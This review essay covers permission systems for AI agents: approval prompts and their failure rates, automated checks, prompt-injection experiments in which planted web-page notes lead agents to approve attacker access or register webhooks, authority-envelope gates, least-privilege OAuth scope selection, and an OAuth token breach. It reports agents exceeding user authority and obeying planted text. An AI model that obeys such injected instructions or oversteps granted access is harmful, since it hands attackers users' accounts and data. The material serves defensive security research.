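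The testers added very little to Anthropic's automated check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and faced no consequences for mistakes, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also benefits commercially if people let its agent work longer without interruption.

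Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. One group had to decide whether to allow each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight of the harmless actions and left the user to decide the other ten. A third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

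The table shows how often people approved some of the unnecessary actions when asked.

| Unnecessary action | Approves everything | Model decides some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
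| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Reducing the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't lead to better decisions. Writing rules in advance didn't help much either, because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. People who wrote rules received 56 prompts about unnecessary actions that they had said before the simulation the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a permission system protects them.

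Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, the assistant offered to buy unrequested travel insurance for $12, which a user could reasonably accept. Participants had nothing real at stake. The own-rules percentages cover only the actions that people had chosen to be asked about. Yan also added people to the own-rules group after random assignment, though the main result was similar without them.

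### Letting software predict the answer

If people answer prompts badly, software could answer for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for user-level permissions and five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. According to Yan, the survey shows that current products often make people choose between repeated approvals and an automated review they can't inspect.

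In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, published at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each person's own permission decisions. They recruited 205 people in the US and excluded two for invalid responses. Each participant decided whether an imaginary assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. The possible answers were "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" and "never".

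The predictor combines two methods. A language model bases its predictions on the person's earlier decisions, along with details such as their age group and trust in AI. A recommendation system, similar to those that suggest films, adds predictions based on people who made similar choices.

In tests on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, the predictor was right 85.1% of the time. It allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. That comes to roughly 350 wrong approvals (about two per person) and 780 wrong refusals.

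The two error rates are almost equal, but a wrong approval can do more harm than a wrong refusal. Users can correct a wrong refusal, though it may interrupt the task, but they can't take back a tax number that a wrong approval has sent to a tool they don't trust. Wu and colleagues recognise that a real product might need fewer wrong approvals. When they accepted only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only 25.9% of the requests. Users would have to decide the rest, which are probably the harder ones.

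Even these results may be optimistic. The test counted only "always" and "never" answers, so it left out cases where people wanted to decide again next time. The predictor was 66.9% accurate when it had no earlier decisions to learn from, and its accuracy rose by 10.8 points once it had seen decisions from one to four of the person's tasks. The test also didn't include an attacker.

People's decisions about sharing data are a poor guide to what is safe. Almost all participants (97%) at least once shared data that a task didn't need. When they mistakenly believed that unnecessary data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that predicted these decisions perfectly would repeat the same mistakes.

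Anthropic's automated check uses the user's messages and the agent's actions rather than copying people's decisions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the pages and files the agent has opened, so text planted in those pages or files can't influence it directly. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

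In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

### When the assistant presses the button

A browser can prevent an assistant from clicking the browser's own approval buttons, but many important approvals appear on ordinary web pages. When an app requests access to an online account, the service displays a consent page and treats a click from a logged-in browser as the account holder's decision. The attackers who hijacked Cyberhaven's extension had to trick an employee into approving their app, but a similar attack on someone using a browser agent might only need to trick the agent.

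In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested agents built on an open-source framework and running Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page about a data export. A two-sentence note planted on the page presents an access request as a step holding up the work. The agent then opens the consent page, which is on another origin, and approves a third party's access to the account.

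The other scenario involves a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends notices of events. The user asks the agent to finish any outstanding setup, and a planted note gives an outside address for the account's billing events.

Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs (53 with access requests and 20 with webhooks). When the page contained a harmless note instead, no agent attempted the action in any of 92 runs. The agents under attack went ahead even though the consent page labelled the requested access "privileged" and, in ten of the attack runs, also included an instruction to review the request first.

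The user didn't knowingly give these approvals, having asked for something else and never seen the consent page. But to the service, the click looked the same as one made by the user.

#### An instruction to the model

Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access and that it shouldn't trust text on web pages. The attack still succeeded in seven of ten runs, and one of ten legitimate approvals failed. With so few runs, the attack's true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

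The same instruction seemed much more effective on another version of the pages, where only one of ten attacks succeeded. That version marked the planted note as untrusted in the page's code and used standard consent terms. The versions differed in several ways, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered. But a developer who had tested the instruction only on that version would have greatly overestimated its effectiveness.

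#### The authority envelope

Hossen's alternative has the service check the request. A request for account access has three parts: the app asking for it, the account, and the scope of the access. The authority envelope is the set of such combinations that the user's task authorises. For a webhook, it contains only the addresses the user named. If *r* is the request and *E* is the envelope, the service completes the request only if:

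r ∈ E

The software sets the envelope of permitted approvals before the agent opens any page, so planted text can change what the agent requests but not what the service accepts. For example, if the user asks for a summary, the envelope is empty and the service rejects every approval. If the user asks the agent to approve one named app for one named account, the service accepts that approval but rejects approval of the same app for any other account.

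With this gate in place, the agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected it every time. Some agents retried, so the service rejected 103 requests in total. All 73 runs in which the user's task named the action succeeded. When the task named one account and the page requested another, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in five of five runs, and the gate stopped it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and didn't try to approve the wrong account.

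This solves Hardy's confused deputy problem in one place, because an agent can no longer use the user's authority to act on whatever a web page names. PAuth similarly has banks check payments against a request the user has signed.

The perfect results are less surprising than they look. The envelope was empty in every attack run, so a gate that worked correctly had to reject the request. The account mismatch and the successful legitimate tasks show that the gate can also distinguish between requests, but the study has several limits:

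- Everything ran on a local test server that required no login. A real service might ask for the password again or require an administrator's approval.
- The main tests covered only two models, with one planted note per scenario. In smaller tests, success varied with the model and the wording of the note.
- Simple pattern matching produced the envelopes from task wordings that Hossen had written in advance. Software that interpreted ordinary requests would make mistakes.
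- The gate didn't check whether the scope of the access suited the user's task.
- A real service would have to know that an agent was using the account, and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages can't influence.

The gate also blocks some legitimate work. If a user asks the agent to follow a trustworthy setup guide, the service will reject the webhook address in the guide until the user includes it in the request. This tradeoff seems reasonable for actions that grant lasting access to an account.

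A user can still undo the gate's protection. In 49 of the 53 access attacks that the gate blocked, the agent's final answer listed approving the access as a next step for the user. A user who trusted the agent might then go to the consent page and approve the attacker's app.

### Whether rarer prompts would work

Defenders of prompts can fairly argue that most of this research tested badly designed ones. Android's warnings were vague and appeared for nearly every app, and Claude Code can ask a developer about dozens or hundreds of commands a day. People might pay more attention to a prompt that appears once a week, before an action they can't undo, and that shows exactly what the assistant will send and to whom.

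There is some evidence that users can judge permission requests. Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands more often early in a session than later. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan because they want a different one. People in Yan's study also responded to what the prompts said, since those asked to approve each action allowed a call to the airport far more often than a public post.

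But fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even early in a session, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Yan's study used only ten prompts, which is few by the standards of current products, and people still approved nearly half of the unnecessary actions. Neither study tested very rare prompts, so the defenders could still be right about those.

Rare prompts would also have to appear at the right moments. An authority envelope could help by allowing whatever the user's task named and prompting only when there is a mismatch. In Hossen's tests, this would have produced no extra prompts in the 73 legitimate runs and at least one in every attack. The prompt should come from the service and show that the user's request didn't mention this access, because the assistant may have just advised the user to approve it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown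 during which users can cancel, which would reduce the number of prompts.

Until someone has tested such prompts, services should refuse mismatched requests for account access or payments and let the user restate the task. Restating it takes more effort than clicking "approve", but the user has to name the app or recipient rather than accept one that an attacker may have chosen.

A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning ordinary users to four versions of the same assistant:

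1. It asks before every action.
2. It asks only before steps that are hard to undo, in general terms.
3. It asks only before those steps, but shows the exact data and recipient.
4. It never asks, and an automated check blocks actions that don't match the request.

A study could have people use the assistant in their own accounts for a month, since they may be more careful when they have something to lose. At a random time, the software would attempt one action that didn't fit the person's task, such as sending a private document to a stranger. It would block the action even if the person approved it. Participants would agree to simulated requests beforehand without knowing when to expect one. A month-long study is practical, as Cao (2020) recruited 1,780 people in ten countries for a 30-day study of how they answered Android's permission requests.

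If each person saw one simulated request, a study with about 100 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 14% to 30%. The researchers should also count the legitimate actions people refused and the tasks they gave up on. If users of the third version caught about as many bad requests as the automated check, prompts would be worth keeping as the last check before an irreversible step. If those users still approved most bad requests, makers should stop treating a user's click as protection against data theft.

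## Whether a smallest sufficient permission can be found

People approve too many permission requests, so it would help if software could work out the smallest permission a task needs and ask only for that. The principle of least privilege assumes that if two permissions would each let an assistant finish a task, one of them is smaller. This is usually true in Microsoft's and Google's permission systems. But sometimes each permission allows things that the other doesn't, and someone has to decide which extra access is less dangerous.

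### How scopes map to operations

Every OAuth scope allows an app to carry out a set of operations. For each of its interfaces, such as Gmail's, Google publishes a machine-readable file that lists the scopes authorising each method. An app needs only one of the scopes listed for a method. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, collected the files for 517 Google interfaces. Of the 23,603 methods with at least one scope, 46% had more than one, and a single method had as many as 73 alternatives.

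Apps reach mail, files, calendars and user accounts in Microsoft 365 through the Microsoft Graph interface, which has a similar table of 919 permissions. A permission's name usually gives the kind of data, the operation and how far the access extends. For example, "User.Read" lets an app read the signed-in user's profile, and "User.Read.All" lets it read every profile in the organisation. Microsoft also gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4.

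Scope names can be misleading. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compared scopes' lists of operations to work out which scopes contain which. In Google Calendar, "events.readonly" sounds broader than "events.public.readonly" but allows fewer methods. In Outlook, "Mail.ReadWrite" doesn't include everything that "Mail.Read" allows.

### How MiniScope computes a minimal set

MiniScope is a program that sits between an assistant and the user's accounts, and it treats the assistant's model as untrusted. It handles a request in four steps:

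1. The assistant submits a plan that lists the operations it wants to call.
2. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the whole plan, taking into account any scopes the user has already granted.
3. If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.
4. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes, and adds the user's real credentials only if the call passes.

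The solver minimises the total cost of the chosen scopes:

minimise Σ cost(s), so that at least one chosen scope allows each operation in the plan

A scope's size is the number of operations it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always give the smallest total size. Suppose a plan has two operations. Scope A allows the first and two others, scope B allows the second and two others, and scope C allows both and two others. Picking separately gives A and B, with a total size of 6, but C alone has a size of 4.

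Language models are worse than the solver at finding the smallest sufficient permission. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the same tables and plans. The three commercial models matched the solver's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and the two open models 20% to 34%. However, the test counted an answer as too broad whenever it scored higher than the solver's on the test's measure of breadth, so some mismatches may have been reasonable by another measure.

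MiniScope can expose an injected instruction if following it would require a new scope. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. Following that instruction requires full access to Gmail, so the user gets a prompt that mentions deleting. But MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that stays within the granted scopes, such as one that sends the reply to the wrong person. Sharma and colleagues make this objection to OAuth scopes in general, because scopes cover a type of operation but not its details.

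### Two minimal grants for one task

Xu investigated how often a task has a single smallest grant. The analysis ignores the scopes' names and privilege levels and compares only what they allow. If M(s) is the set of operations that scope s allows, then s is no larger than scope t when:

M(s) ⊆ M(t)

A grant is a set of one or more scopes, and it allows everything that any of them allows. A grant is sufficient if it allows everything the task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. When a task has two minimal grants, neither allows only part of what the other allows, so this comparison can't rank them.

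For example, an assistant might need to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Two scopes are each minimal for this task:

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Google services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods counted as changing something | 144 | 61 |

The first scope can change data in BigQuery. The second is Google's read-only scope, but it covers far more services. The 61 methods in it that appear to change data may be misclassified, because the count relies mainly on the type of web request each method uses. A company worried about sabotage would prefer the read-only scope, while one worried about data theft might prefer the BigQuery scope, because a hijacked assistant could reach fewer services with it. MiniScope's solver would also choose the BigQuery scope if it counted methods across all of Google's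 services, but only because that scope allows 286 methods and the read-only scope allows 565. That count doesn't reflect which risk matters more.

On Microsoft Graph, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had no single smallest grant, depending on whether the app acted for a work user, for a personal user or on its own. The highest figure comes from only 24 tasks. On Google, the rate was 3.2% for tasks built around one kind of resource. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer-grained scopes.

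These tasks came from the tables, not from watching people use assistants. A Google task was all the methods for one kind of resource, and a Graph task was a group of operations with similar addresses. A real request, such as finding the latest invoice, might need only one or two operations. Random sets of two to five Google methods gave rates of 3.4% to 4.0%, so Google's low rate doesn't seem to depend on how the methods were grouped into tasks. Graph had no such check, so its rate in real use could be quite different.

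Many of these choices are also easy in practice. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, an app could use a grant that allows six operations or one that allows 265. Neither grant contains the other, but few administrators would hesitate to choose the smaller one. Xu compared such pairs on four measures: operations allowed, operations that change something, services reached, and access to administrative functions. At least two measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the Google pairs and 15.7% to 23.4% of pairs in the two main Graph modes. Hard choices are therefore much rarer than the 30% figure suggests.

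Microsoft's privilege levels are too coarse to help much with these choices. In the two main modes, 67.4% to 74.4% of the pairs had the same level. In one case, two permissions had the same level although one reached 355 endpoints and the other 11. Even among pairs where one grant clearly contained the other, about 61% had the same level.

Microsoft and Google could remove these conflicts by adding permissions. If two grants are both sufficient for a task, a new permission that covers only their overlap would also be sufficient, and smaller than either. Often it would just be an intermediate permission within an area the vendor already covers.

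### How models choose between grants

Xu then gave six leading models, each from a different company, a list of sufficient grants for each of 285 Graph tasks. Some grants were larger than necessary, and the models had to pick the one that gave the least extra authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Models did much worse in the MiniScope test, probably because finding the right scopes in a large table is harder than choosing from a short list.

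A minimal grant can still be a poor choice. The models picked a grant that was smallest on all four measures only 66.7% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

In a separate test, every option was minimal. When the models saw only the permissions' names, they chose the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time and the widest 20.6%. Telling them how many operations each grant allowed raised the rate for the narrowest to 79.9%. Three of the models then chose it almost every time, but the other three did so only 53% to 76% of the time. Ordinary code can compare these counts without error, so there is little reason to leave the comparison to a model.

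### What office apps request

Finding the smallest sufficient permission only helps if developers request it, and many appear to ask for more. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) found 8,232 apps that connect to Microsoft 365 in Microsoft's marketplace, which doesn't list the permissions each app requests. They obtained both a description and a list of permissions for 1,069 apps by installing apps in a test organisation and using data from other stores and their own university. Administrators also have trouble finding out an app's permissions when they decide whether to allow it. For example, the Wikipedia app's installation screen gives some information about permissions in Teams but none in Word.

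The apps requested between one and 32 permissions each. About a fifth of the AI meeting assistants requested more than ten. The researchers used the apps' descriptions to group them into 24 topics, then looked for apps whose permissions were unusual for their topic. All three detection methods flagged 139 apps, or 13%, as unusual.

Some of these requests are hard to justify. Vacation Tracker, which manages time off, could change every calendar in an organisation and asked to change users' mailbox settings. The project management tool monday.com asked for permission to change how users prove their identity when they log in.

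But the method finds rare permissions rather than excessive ones, so 13% isn't the share of apps with too much access. It flagged Brochesia, a tool for on-site technicians, for using permissions limited to a single team, which few other apps do. It didn't flag two notification apps that requested permission to read Teams conversations, because many other notification apps request it too. Longo and colleagues also examined eight of the flagged apps by hand. They conclude that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the apps support this for only about four.

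There seems to be no similar study of Google Workspace apps. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. For each connector, they compared the number of methods its requested scopes allowed with the number allowed by the smallest set of scopes that would support its advertised functions.

| Service | ChatGPT connector | Claude connector |
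|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 requested, 32 needed | 32 requested, 32 needed |
| Google Calendar | 12 requested, 5 needed | 15 requested, 15 needed |
| Google storage | 27 requested, 27 needed | 45 requested, 27 needed |
| Notion | 32 requested, 13 needed | 32 requested, 29 needed |
| Dropbox | 44 requested, 25 needed | Not tested |

Six of the nine connectors requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered features for reading email, but its scopes also allowed it to change and delete email. Claude's extra access to Google storage came from a scope that users could decline. These figures are from 2025, and both companies may have changed their connectors since.

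On the wider web, Dimova and colleagues found that 18.5% of OAuth deployments request unnecessary scopes, according to *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025). A study of browser extensions found that 59% had unused permissions, but it used a different test.

Scopes that the assistant has no function to use are still a risk, because someone who steals the connector's token can use everything its scopes allow. A hijacked model can't delete email through a connector that only reads it, even if the connector's scopes allow deletion.

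### Fitting permissions to each workplace task

Companies often give an AI agent one fixed set of permissions for all its work. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes choosing them afresh for each task. An agent would get a permission only if it passed three checks:

- The agent's department is allowed to have the permission.
- A classifier that reads the task description, separately from the agent, predicts that the task needs it.
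- It doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a company database and sending external email.

For example, an engineering agent summarising a page in Confluence, a company's internal knowledge base, would get permission only to read Confluence. If planted text fooled the classifier, the agent could still get at most its department's permissions, minus the forbidden combinations.

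Noyan hasn't yet tested whether this design prevents attacks. The study's main product is a set of 600 tasks for a fictional software company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. A human reviewer checked 60 of the tasks and mostly agreed with the labels.

In 46 cases, a task initially needed a permission that the department wasn't allowed to have. After revisions to the company's policy, three remained. This shows that invented tasks can reveal gaps in a policy, but not that the company became safer, since one way to close such a gap is to allow the department more permissions.

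The list of 15 permissions mostly avoids the problem of competing grants because each permission covers a different tool or action. But like OAuth scopes, the permissions don't limit details such as an email's recipient.

The design also has a mode in which the agent keeps all of its department's permissions and the software only records the calls it would have blocked. Before turning the restrictions on, a company could use these records to find out how many legitimate tasks would fail.

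### A breach through a standing grant

In 2026, attackers used an AI app's access to a work account to break into Vercel, which hosts websites and apps. The app was Context AI's Office Suite, whose AI agents produced documents and could act in the user's other apps. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), the company stopped an intruder in its cloud systems in March. In April it learned that the intruder had probably also stolen some users' OAuth tokens and appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings apparently permitted.

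Vercel (2026) confirms that the breach began with Context AI. The attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker was then able to decrypt some customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and access keys. Vercel also warns that the theft from Context AI could affect hundreds of its users at many organisations.

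The two companies agree on how the breach started, although each has a reason to emphasise the other's mistakes. Neither company's statement lists the scopes that "Allow All" covered or explains how the attacker got from a token to control of the whole account. So it is unclear whether a narrower grant would have stopped the attack or only slowed it.

Nothing in either account suggests prompt injection. The attacker used the stolen token without going through the assistant, so neither a model more resistant to it nor approval prompts in the assistant would have helped. The head of a security company told SecurityBrief UK that the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, which affected hundreds of customers, had also relied on OAuth tokens stolen from a company that connects to other services.

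### Expiry, step-by-step requests and visible alternatives

A grant that ended with the employee's session would probably have been useless to someone who stole the token later, provided the service that issued the token enforced the expiry. MiniScope discards an assistant's permissions at the end of a session unless the user has made them permanent, but it keeps the user's real credentials in its own store. An attacker who broke into that store could use them without passing MiniScope's checks. Running MiniScope on each user's own device, which Zhu and colleagues say is possible, would at least avoid keeping thousands of people's credentials in one place. Some regular jobs need lasting access, but an administrator could renew it every month, so that an app nobody uses any more would lose it.

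An assistant can also request permissions one step at a time. Xu simulated this for 23,448 sequences of two to eight Google methods. When software took the narrowest available grant at each step, it ended with a minimal grant for the whole sequence at least 98.8% of the time. So asking gradually rarely adds unnecessary access on Google, and an assistant that stops early never gets permissions for the steps it didn't reach. The simulation didn't cover Graph, where competing grants are more common.

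Asking for permissions gradually leads to more prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use with MiniScope, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Later requests are also riskier because the assistant may already have read planted text. Noyan suggests granting low-risk permissions fairly freely, but high-risk ones only when the classifier is confident that the task needs them. This should reduce prompts, as long as the classifier receives only the user's request, not the pages the assistant has read.

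When a task has several minimal grants, Xu recommends showing them to whoever approves the request. Software should first remove any grant that another option matches or beats on every measure. It can do this from the vendors' tables, without a model. It should then describe the remaining options by what they allow, such as "can change data in BigQuery" or "can read data in 27 Google services", because the scope names don't make this clear.

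If there is an administrator, they should make this choice, preferably as a general rule. For an assistant that reads strangers' text, a sensible default is the grant that lets it read the least private data, unless that grant also lets it write where an attacker can see. Gemini did this when it copied private meetings into a new calendar event.
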